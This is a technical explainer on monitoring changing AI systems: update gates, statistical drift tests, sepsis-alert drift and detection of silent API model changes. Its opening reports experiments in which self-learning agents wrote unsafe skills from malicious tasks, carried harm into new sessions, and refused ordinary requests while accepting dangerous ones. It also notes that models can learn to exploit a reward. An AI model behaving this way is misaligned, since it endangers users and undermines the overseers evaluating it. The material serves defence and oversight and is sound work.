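Mao and colleagues studied what happens when some of the experience an agent learns from is harmful. Each of their 25 test sequences contained nine malicious tasks and nine related but harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session where the agent kept only its skill library. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method tested, and harm carried over into the new session in 15. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations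 and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a team that measured only task success would often have approved an update that made the agent more dangerous.

These experiments used simulated tasks, and Mao and colleagues ran all four of their agents on the same underlying model. An attacker who writes nine of every 21 tasks is also more persistent than most real users would be. The results show that a system can become less safe as it changes itself, even when its tasks are harmless, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products.

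Most simple remedies have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%. Mao and colleagues had more success with SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. On one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. SafeEvolve also removed some useful steps. A variant that preserved those steps cut harm by 16.0 points and kept task success within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

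### How an update gate works

An update gate is the set of tests that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The team first freezes a reference version, including its weights, instructions, memory, tools and settings. If any of these is missing, a later comparison may measure a difference in settings rather than the effect of the update, and a rollback may not restore the old behaviour.

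The team then runs the candidate and the reference version on the same old tasks. A common rule is to approve the candidate if its score shows no statistically significant fall, but this rewards small tests, which rarely find anything significant. A gate should put the burden of proof on the new version. In the monitoring test that Dolin and colleagues propose, the null hypothesis is that performance has not fallen by more than the tolerance. A gate can reverse this and assume

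M₀ − M₁ ≥ δ,

where M₀ is the reference version's accuracy, M₁ is the candidate's and δ is the largest acceptable loss. The candidate passes only if the data reject this assumption. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 2 points, a 5% error rate and versions that disagree on 10% of items, the team needs about 1,550 paired items for an 80% chance of approving a candidate that is exactly as good as the reference version.

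New skills need a different test, which checks that an update meant to improve something has done so. Feng and colleagues combine the two requirements, so a candidate must be better than the reference on at least one measure and no worse by more than the margin on any other.

Safety behaviour needs its own pass mark, because if the team averages it with task success, a more capable candidate can pass while refusing fewer dangerous requests. The safety tests should also include ordinary requests that the system should accept, since the experiments by Zhao and colleagues produced agents that accepted dangerous requests and refused ordinary ones.

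Next, the team can run the candidate beside the current version on copies of live requests, without showing users the candidate's answers. This tests the candidate on current work at no risk to users, as long as the software blocks any emails, payments or other actions an agent attempts. But the test can't show how people would respond to the candidate, so it won't reveal a feedback loop.

Staged release can reveal rare faults in an update. The team sends a small random share of users to the new version, compares them with the rest and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the system receives a million requests a day. In one day at 1% of traffic, there is a 63% chance that the fault occurs at least once, and somebody still has to notice it. In one day at 10%, it would occur about ten times.

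Cursor's published process includes several of these steps. The company checked each candidate for regressions and also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, finding that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These measures are useful for judging what customers want, but they resemble the user reactions that the training rewards. A model that has learned to exploit the reward may also do well on these measures, so a gate also needs measures that are not used in training.

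### When an agent's memory changes every hour

An agent that rewrites its memory hourly has 168 versions a week. If 10,000 users each have their own memory, there are 1.68 million versions a week, and nobody can run 1,550 checked items on each. Even a quick automatic test after every change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce more than one false alarm a day on average for a single agent, because it would run 24 times a day. So the team has to divide the gate into parts that run at different speeds.

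The fastest part of the testing checks each new entry. In SafeEvolve, a critic model reads a proposed skill together with its history and marks unsafe passages. A second model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the software ranks candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that repeatedly precede harm. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a stricter check that accepts a change to the library only when evidence shows that the change makes nothing worse, though this can protect only the situations the evidence covers.

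Checking entries one at a time will miss harm from their combined effect. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, each memory was harmless, but retrieving more of them made the agent less safe. A slower part of the gate should therefore test the whole memory. New entries can wait in a separate store until, for example, a nightly test approves them as a batch, though the agent must then wait a day to use what it has learned. *MemSkill* (2026) similarly saves a snapshot after each round of changes and returns to the best earlier one if the new one performs worse. It also limits how many skills can change in one round, which makes a bad change easier to find.

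The team can also test how the agent learns, using task sequences like those Mao and colleagues built. Testers take a fresh copy of the agent through a fixed series of tasks, some of them harmful, clear everything except its memory, and then give it harmless work. They compare the results with those of a copy that was not allowed to learn. The team can run this test whenever the model or the memory software changes. One result applies to every user's agent, but the test can't show what a particular user has taught theirs.

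Some limits should be enforced outside the agent's memory. If separate software caps refunds at $50, an agent that learns to hand out refunds can do less damage before the next test. The service agent in the experiment by Shao and colleagues changed abruptly after one well-rated refund, so the timing of tests should depend on the number of tasks the agent has handled as well as the time passed.

### Small losses that add up

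If a gate lets each update be slightly worse than the version before it, a system can keep declining without ever failing a test. A system that starts at 90% accuracy and may lose up to one percentage point per update could fall to 80% after ten updates that all passed. Researchers who test new drugs against existing ones call this bio-creep. A drug that is almost as good as the last becomes the standard for the next, and after several rounds the newest may be much worse than the first.

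Feng and colleagues simulated bio-creep in medical software that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The gate allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure. In one simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

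| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, alternating quality |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the last approved version allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals. In the declining simulation, this rule led to an average of nearly ten approved versions, counting the original, and performance fell by about 7 points on both measures.

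Comparing each update with the original is easy and prevents most of that loss, but it doesn't protect later improvements. If a system rises from 90% to 95%, a version at 89% still passes a test that allows a one-point drop from the original. In the alternating simulation, about 43 versions passed this test, and accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the proposed updates.

Comparing a candidate with every approved version keeps it from falling far below the original or below any later improvement. With a single measure, the team only needs to compare the candidate with the best version so far, but with several measures, different versions may be best on different measures.

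Repeated testing creates another risk, because each test may approve a bad version by chance. At a 5% error rate, tests would approve about five of every 100 bad versions. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, this budget allows an error rate of roughly 1% for each version.

The stricter rule delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose proposals were all large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under the strict rule, 77.1% when the gate compared each update only with the last version, and 79.0% when it approved everything. That delay seems acceptable where the main danger is a slow decline. A team whose updates are rare and large may reasonably choose a looser rule.

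All these comparisons should use current data, so the team should keep the original version and run it again on today's cases.

Rerunning old versions doesn't solve the problem if their ranking keeps changing. In a simulation where inferior candidates looked better at certain times, the strict rule approved some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the unchanged original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for shifting data. Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, with automatic rules approving daily updates and human experts fully reviewing the system every couple of years. A system that changes every few hours would probably need that review much sooner.

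## Detecting drift in a system's live data

An update gate tests a system when somebody changes it. Inputs and correct answers can also change when nobody has touched the system, and only live data will show that. An operator that runs its own system can store every input and output and compare them with the baseline immediately. Ground truth usually arrives later and for fewer cases, so the operator needs some methods that work without it.

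### Comparing inputs with the baseline

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as patients' ages. For any value z, let F₀(z) be the share of baseline cases at or below z, and F₁(z) the share of recent cases. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F₀(z) − F₁(z)|.

Suppose 40% of a hospital's baseline patients were aged 50 or under, only 25% of recent patients are, and the gap is smaller at every other age cutoff. The largest gap, D, is then 0.15. If nothing has changed and each sample has n cases, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) in 5% of tests. For samples of 200, that limit is 0.136, so the test flags a change. For samples of 100, the limit is 0.19, so the test would not flag the same gap. For samples of 10,000, it is 0.019, so the test would flag a gap of two percentage points.

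Most inputs have many features. The operator can test each one separately and divide the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of features, which is called a Bonferroni correction. But separate tests miss changes in how features combine. A clinic might see the same overall distributions of ages and blood pressures as before, but with the high readings now in younger patients.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, from near 0 for very different cases to 1 for identical ones. A common choice is

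k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new cases about as much as they resemble each other, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old cases, 0.62 among new ones and 0.55 between the groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. Software checks whether that is large by shuffling the cases between the two groups many times and recalculating MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as big. For text or images, a model first turns each input into a list of numbers.

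In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of these tests. They altered two standard collections of small images, for instance by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing examples of one class. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a Bonferroni correction, to the probabilities that an image classifier gave to each class. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The best version of MMD detected 43% from 100 images and 61% from 1,000. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones.

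### Harmless changes and invisible ones

Many changes in the inputs do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as one random sample split in two. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier's performance, and neither did a shift in another collection, where the new photographs showed the same objects from different angles. An operator with plenty of traffic will detect many harmless shifts like these. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for medical AI, most research still detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

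As a follow-up, Rabanser and colleagues suggested training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then having people work out the correct answers for the cases it most confidently labels as new. If the system does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer checked answers than a random sample would, but it can't give the overall error rate because it tests the most unusual cases.

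Later methods try to signal only harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M. It trains a classifier with a range of plausible final layers instead of one, so that software can draw many slightly different classifiers from it. On familiar data, the software records how often the most divergent of these disagrees with the main prediction. It signals a problem when disagreement on live data is higher than nearly all the recorded values. The classifiers are expected to disagree most on cases their training did not prepare them for, where errors are also most likely.

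The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With 50 new cases and a 10% false-alarm rate, the methods detected the shift this often:

| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
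| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement methods were more consistent across the three datasets, although D3M's results on the heart records varied widely from run to run. Detectron did about as well, but it needs the original training data and further training for every test, which may be impractical in a hospital.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years. D3M raised few alarms in this case, and the older tests raised more. When the researchers trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

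No monitor can detect a harmful change from the inputs alone if the change leaves them unchanged, as a revised diagnostic threshold does. Anything the monitor calculates is a function T(X) of the inputs, and if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), even if P(Y|X) changes. Adding the system's outputs doesn't help, since a fixed model produces them from the same inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two domains, and every label-free measure showed a change of exactly zero.

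D3M has the same limit. Its classifiers all learned the old answers, so they will keep agreeing on an answer that has become wrong. Users' corrections can reveal the problem because they depend on what the right answer is now, but these corrections are already a rough kind of ground truth.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

An operator can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data if it is willing to assume that something has stayed the same. Importance weighting reuses old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become common. Take again the model that is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If hard cases rise from 20% to 60% of traffic, each old hard case counts three times (0.60/0.20) and each old easy case counts half (0.40/0.80). The weighted accuracy is

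0.80 × 0.5 × 95% + 0.20 × 3 × 70% = 80%,

which is correct, and nobody had to check a single new case.

The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. If a new rule made half the answers to hard cases wrong, the estimate would still be 80%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly make this assumption. Importance weighting also fails when live traffic contains new kinds of cases, because the old sample has no similar cases to reweight.

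Another approach uses the model's confidence in its answers. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its accuracy, so the operator can work out accuracy from the outputs. But a model calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs are unfamiliar.

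A third family assumes that only the frequency of each answer has changed, and that cases with the same answer look as they did before. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have flu and 5% of those who don't. If a share π of patients has flu, the model should flag

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)

of them. When 10% have flu, it flags 12.5% and is right in 93.5% of cases. If the flagged share rises to 27.5%, the formula gives π = 30%, and accuracy must have fallen to 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 95% = 90.5%. This works for an ordinary winter. It fails if another illness with similar symptoms arrives, because the formula will count those patients as flu cases. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) points out that adapting to a shift is infeasible without some specific assumption about its nature.

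These estimates can be rough even when they work. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared two estimators as the mix of predicted classes moved away from its usual pattern. Most of the better estimator's results were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which is close enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but far too coarse to detect a fall of 3 points. That estimator also used the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so its results would probably be misleading if the true mix changed. Label-free estimates are most useful for deciding where to pay for ground-truth labels.

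### Adding up small rises in the error rate

With ground truth, the operator can count errors. Suppose people check 200 random cases a day, and the system's error rate rises from its normal 5% (an average of 10 errors a day) to 6.5% (13 a day). One day with 13 errors is unremarkable, because an unchanged system makes at least that many on about one day in five. But an average of 13 a day over two weeks would be very unlikely if the system had not changed.

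The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across days:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is the number of errors on day t, μ is the normal daily average and k is an allowance for chance. The operator raises an alarm when the running sum S_t exceeds a limit h. k is usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect, so here k is 1.5. Each day adds the number of errors above 11.5 (μ + k) to the sum or subtracts the number below it, but the sum never goes below zero. If the first four days bring 13, 14, 9 and 16 errors, the sum goes to 1.5, 4, 1.5 and 6.

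While the error rate is 5%, the sum tends to fall by 1.5 a day and stays near zero. At 6.5% it tends to rise by 1.5 a day, and with h = 12 the alarm comes after about eight days. The table compares this with rules applied to each day separately. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation with the sum starting at zero.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the rise |
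|---|---|---|
| 19 or more errors in a day | 172 days | 16 days |
| 20 or more errors in a day | 375 days | 27 days |
| CUSUM with h = 12 | about 230 days | about 8 days |
| CUSUM with h = 15 | about 550 days | about 10 days |

CUSUM with h = 15 gives fewer false alarms than the 20-error limit and detects the rise in well under half the time. The single-day rules are slower because they ignore data from earlier days, but they are still useful for sudden failures. A day with 22 errors would exceed the 20-error limit but would raise the CUSUM sum from zero to only 10.5, below the alarm threshold of 15, so an operator may want both rules. Any wait for the correct answers adds to all these detection times.

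The baseline has to be accurate. If the normal error rate is 5.5% but the operator believes it is 5%, CUSUM with h = 12 will give a false alarm about every six weeks. This mistake is easy to make, since an error rate measured on 2,000 cases has a standard error of about half a percentage point. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops said that teams also need to set thresholds that trigger a review.

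### The cost of repeated looks

Automated tests take little effort to run, so teams may run them too often. An hourly test at the 5% significance level gives about 438 false alarms a year if the data doesn't change. People who receive that many will stop reading them.

To average only one false alarm a year, the team would have to set the significance level at about 0.011%, and each test would then miss many more real changes.

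Repeatedly testing the same data as it accumulates also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team plans a test at the 5% level but checks the p-value at ten equally spaced points, ready to stop when it drops below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If the team never stops checking, it will eventually get one. An ordinary p-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link this practice of repeated checking to scientists' recent failures to reproduce published findings.

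### How e-values allow continuous checking

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money a team holds after a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, case by case, that the error rate is above an acceptable limit. If the null hypothesis is true and the rate is within the limit, the team cannot make money on average. If the $1 grows to a large sum, the null hypothesis is probably false.

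Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this to live systems. After t cases the team has

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, ε is the highest acceptable error rate and λ is the size of each bet. The team may choose each λ in the light of earlier cases but not the current one. It raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, the alarm comes at $20.

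A theorem called Ville's inequality explains why the team can look at any time. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with gambling. In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most 50%. Likewise, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. These limits hold however often the team looks, so checking every hour doesn't add to the risk of a false alarm.

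If ε is 5% and every λ is 0.316 in the earlier example, each error multiplies the money by 1.3 and each correct answer by 0.984. These factors are likelihood ratios, which divide the probability of each result at a 6.5% error rate by its probability at a 5% error rate (6.5/5 = 1.3 and 93.5/95 = 0.984). *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest e-value. A day with 13 errors in 200 cases multiplies the money by 1.54, and seven such days turn $1 into about $21, which triggers the alarm.

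That calculation makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that the error rate rose on the day the betting began. A normal day, with 10 errors, multiplies the money by 0.67. After 30 normal days, the dollar has shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent, and reaching $20 would then take about five weeks at 13 errors a day. The team can reduce this problem by betting less while the system is doing well. It can also start again with a new dollar each month, but that allows up to 0.6 false alarms a year on average.

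CUSUM's running sum behaves almost exactly like the logarithm of the money in this bet, scaled to count errors, except that it restarts whenever it falls to zero. The restarts let CUSUM detect a late change quickly, but they remove the lifetime guarantee, so a false alarm is certain eventually. CUSUM seems the better choice for a system that will run for years if a false alarm takes only an hour of somebody's time. E-values are worth the slower detection where an alarm would stop a production line, an example from Timans and colleagues.

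### Combining a few checked answers with many unchecked ones

Checking 200 answers a day is beyond many teams. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of checked answers with the verdicts of another model on a much larger number. In its basic form, the estimate is

error rate according to the model on unchecked cases + (true error rate − error rate according to the model) on checked cases.

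Suppose an AI judge marks 8% of 3,000 answers as wrong, and people have checked none of them. On another 200 answers that people have also checked, the judge marks 7% as wrong and people mark 10%. The judge seems to undercount errors by about 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. If the 200 answers are a random sample of the same traffic, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. A good judge also makes the estimate more precise than the 200 checked answers alone would. Because a bad judge adds little, the method uses earlier data to set how much weight the judge gets.

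In simulations, the researchers supplied one checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each step. They first gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, and its error rate crossed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the checked cases did so at about step 800. A monitor with no checked cases never raised an alarm. They then gave a small language model harder questions, and its error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with checked cases alone. With GPT-4.1, the best judge they tried, the alarm came at about step 450.

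The saving in these tests was modest, between about 12% and 30% of the time from crossing the limit to the alarm. Both monitors were slow partly because they track the average error rate since release, which a recent decline barely moves after a long good record. The researchers also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their tests, which many operators would find too high. Even so, a few checked answers are worth having. Zhang and colleagues note that monitors without any must assume that the model is calibrated, which is hard to verify.

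### Sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff about patients who may be developing it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many.

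Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the fourth week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

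The weekly figures show why it matters which number an operator tracks. In the second week, the total was an ordinary 911 alerts a day, but patient numbers were falling, and the share of patients with alerts had already risen to 11% after nine weeks at 9% or 10%. It reached 15% a week later. A chart of that share across all the hospitals would have shown the change early and without ground truth, though not whether the alerts were wrong.

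Accounts of the cause differ. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the hospital's AI committee, chaired by one of them, to stop using the model. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, though the two papers share an author. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. If Finlayson and colleagues are right, the flu formula above would have been misleading here, because it would have counted feverish COVID-19 patients as sepsis cases.

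Switching off the alerts was still reasonable given what the hospital knew. Even accurate alerts take up nurses' time when a ward is short of staff, and Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, so it may not suit COVID-19. But neither paper reports what happened to patients with sepsis while the alerts were off, so they can't show whether the pause did more good than harm.

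Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine statistical monitoring with an easy way for staff to report problems. They also advise checking for mundane causes. For instance, a routine update to a hospital's records software can change the definition of a variable that a model depends on.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes the performance of clinical models in live use as understudied, since most developers have evaluated their models on past records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* helps to establish a baseline for normal performance. Across 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, the model it studied flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. That is about six false alerts for every true one, a ratio that can occur without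 a disruption such as a pandemic.

The ratio of false alerts to true ones is a poor measure of drift because it depends on how common sepsis is. If the share of stays with sepsis doubled to 6.6%, and the model still flagged 62% of stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without, the ratio would fall by about half, to fewer than three false alerts for every true one. The model would appear to have improved, though it was no better at telling the two groups apart. To find out whether the model itself has got worse, a hospital should track the two percentages separately, using patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed.

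## Detecting that a third-party model has changed

The provider of a third-party model can change it without notice, whereas a company that runs its own model knows when its engineers replace the weights. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warns that such silent updates can damage an application's functions, formatting and safety limits. Customers can look for a change only in the model's answers, but random sampling and rounding make these vary even when the model stays the same.

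The customer can choose the inputs, which is an advantage over an operator who watches live data. If it sends the same prompts with the same settings in March and April, a change in what users ask cannot explain a difference in the answers. Let P and Q be the distributions of answers in March and April. The null hypothesis is P = Q. A useful test rejects this hypothesis often when the model has changed and rarely when it hasn't, and is cheap enough to repeat for years. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, but closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

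### Version labels

Many providers offer dated versions of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The system behind a dated name may still change, though customers tend to assume it won't. OpenAI has attached a label called system_fingerprint to its responses, which it says identifies the configuration of its servers. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these labels over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six model names at temperature zero. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. The dated names varied too, with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returning 129 different labels.

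A customer who treated every new label as a new model would therefore get constant alarms. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label covers, and many of the changes in it may have no effect on the answers. The company has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface. Customers who want to know whether a model has changed have to test its outputs.

### Comparing whole responses

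Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply maximum mean discrepancy, the measure used above to compare old and new inputs, to a model's answers. Their standard test uses 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. The model continues each extract for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, and the tester collects about ten continuations per extract from each of the two sources, or 250 from each source in all. The test scores the similarity of two continuations of the same extract by counting the positions where they have the same token:

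k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

If each word were one token, "The book appeared in London" and "The book appeared in Paris" would score 4 out of 5, because four of the five words match by position. When old answers match each other more often than they match new ones, the discrepancy is large and the test signals a change. The score is crude, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it and can make two nearly identical texts match almost nowhere. But it is quick to calculate, and the test needed fewer samples with it than with the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried.

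The test was tried on five openly published models altered by quantization or by watermarking, which adjusts word choices so that software can recognise the text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest of the changes.

Many providers return plain text instead of separate tokens, which makes changes harder to detect. When the test compared answers character by character, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

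Another of their experiments helps explain why much cheaper tests can work. They trained a Llama model further on computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. Training can therefore change a model's answers to unrelated prompts.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. An endpoint is a network address at which a provider serves one model. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. This comparison shows whether an endpoint serves the expected model. To detect a change, a customer can run the same test against the endpoint's own earlier answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and those using Wikipedia extracts cost at most 14 cents. Running a 14-cent audit every hour would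 cost about $1,200 a year.

### Tracking log probabilities

The text of an answer shows which tokens the model drew, but not their probabilities. A customer would need 2,500 answers to estimate a 50% probability from text alone with a standard error of one percentage point. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token, so 50% becomes −0.69. With log probabilities, the customer can get several of the model's probabilities directly from one answer.

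The method that Chauvin and colleagues built on this sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Even these numbers fluctuate from one request to the next, because of the rounding differences described earlier. The method therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log probability and compares the averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|,

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i and n is the number of tokens seen in either sample. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 in the old sample and −0.53, −1.14 and −2.51 in the new one, the gaps are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and S is 0.06. When a token is missing from one answer's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

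A permutation test, the shuffling method described earlier for inputs, then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. If nothing has changed, every way of assigning the labels "old" and "new" to the answers is equally likely. Suppose four old answers give a token log probabilities of −0.99, −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02, and four new ones give −1.07, −1.08, −1.09 and −1.10. The averages differ by 0.08. There are 70 ways to split eight numbers into two groups of four, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. With ten answers on each side there are 184,756 splits, so software tries a random selection of them.

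The test works for any noise distribution, but it assumes that an unchanged model's outputs don't depend on when requests are sent. That may be false if the noise varies with server load. A customer who compares a sample from a busy afternoon with one from a quiet night may mistake the difference in traffic for a change in the model. Spreading each sample over a full day reduces this risk.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, in amounts from tiny to severe. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model produces a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,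 and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Sent each hour | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x", once | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from a public benchmark | 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt per hour. The AUC figures come from tests with ten answers per prompt on each side of the comparison, so a customer spending $0.14 a year needs ten hours to collect a new sample. Collecting ten new answers per prompt every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

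The clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price, since the AUC intervals for the two methods overlap heavily. Log probabilities were also more sensitive to small changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half the weights. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adds a few small matrices to a model instead of adjusting all its weights. One LoRA training step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did.

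A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The researchers compared each unaltered model with itself 1,000 times, too few to measure a false-alarm rate much below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, hourly tests would produce about nine false alarms a year. The benchmark also simulated other users' traffic on the researchers' own machines, while a commercial provider may send successive requests to different kinds of hardware. Customers should therefore measure each endpoint's normal variation before setting a threshold.

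### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that works without them. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by g. At temperature T, the model chooses the first with probability

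p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

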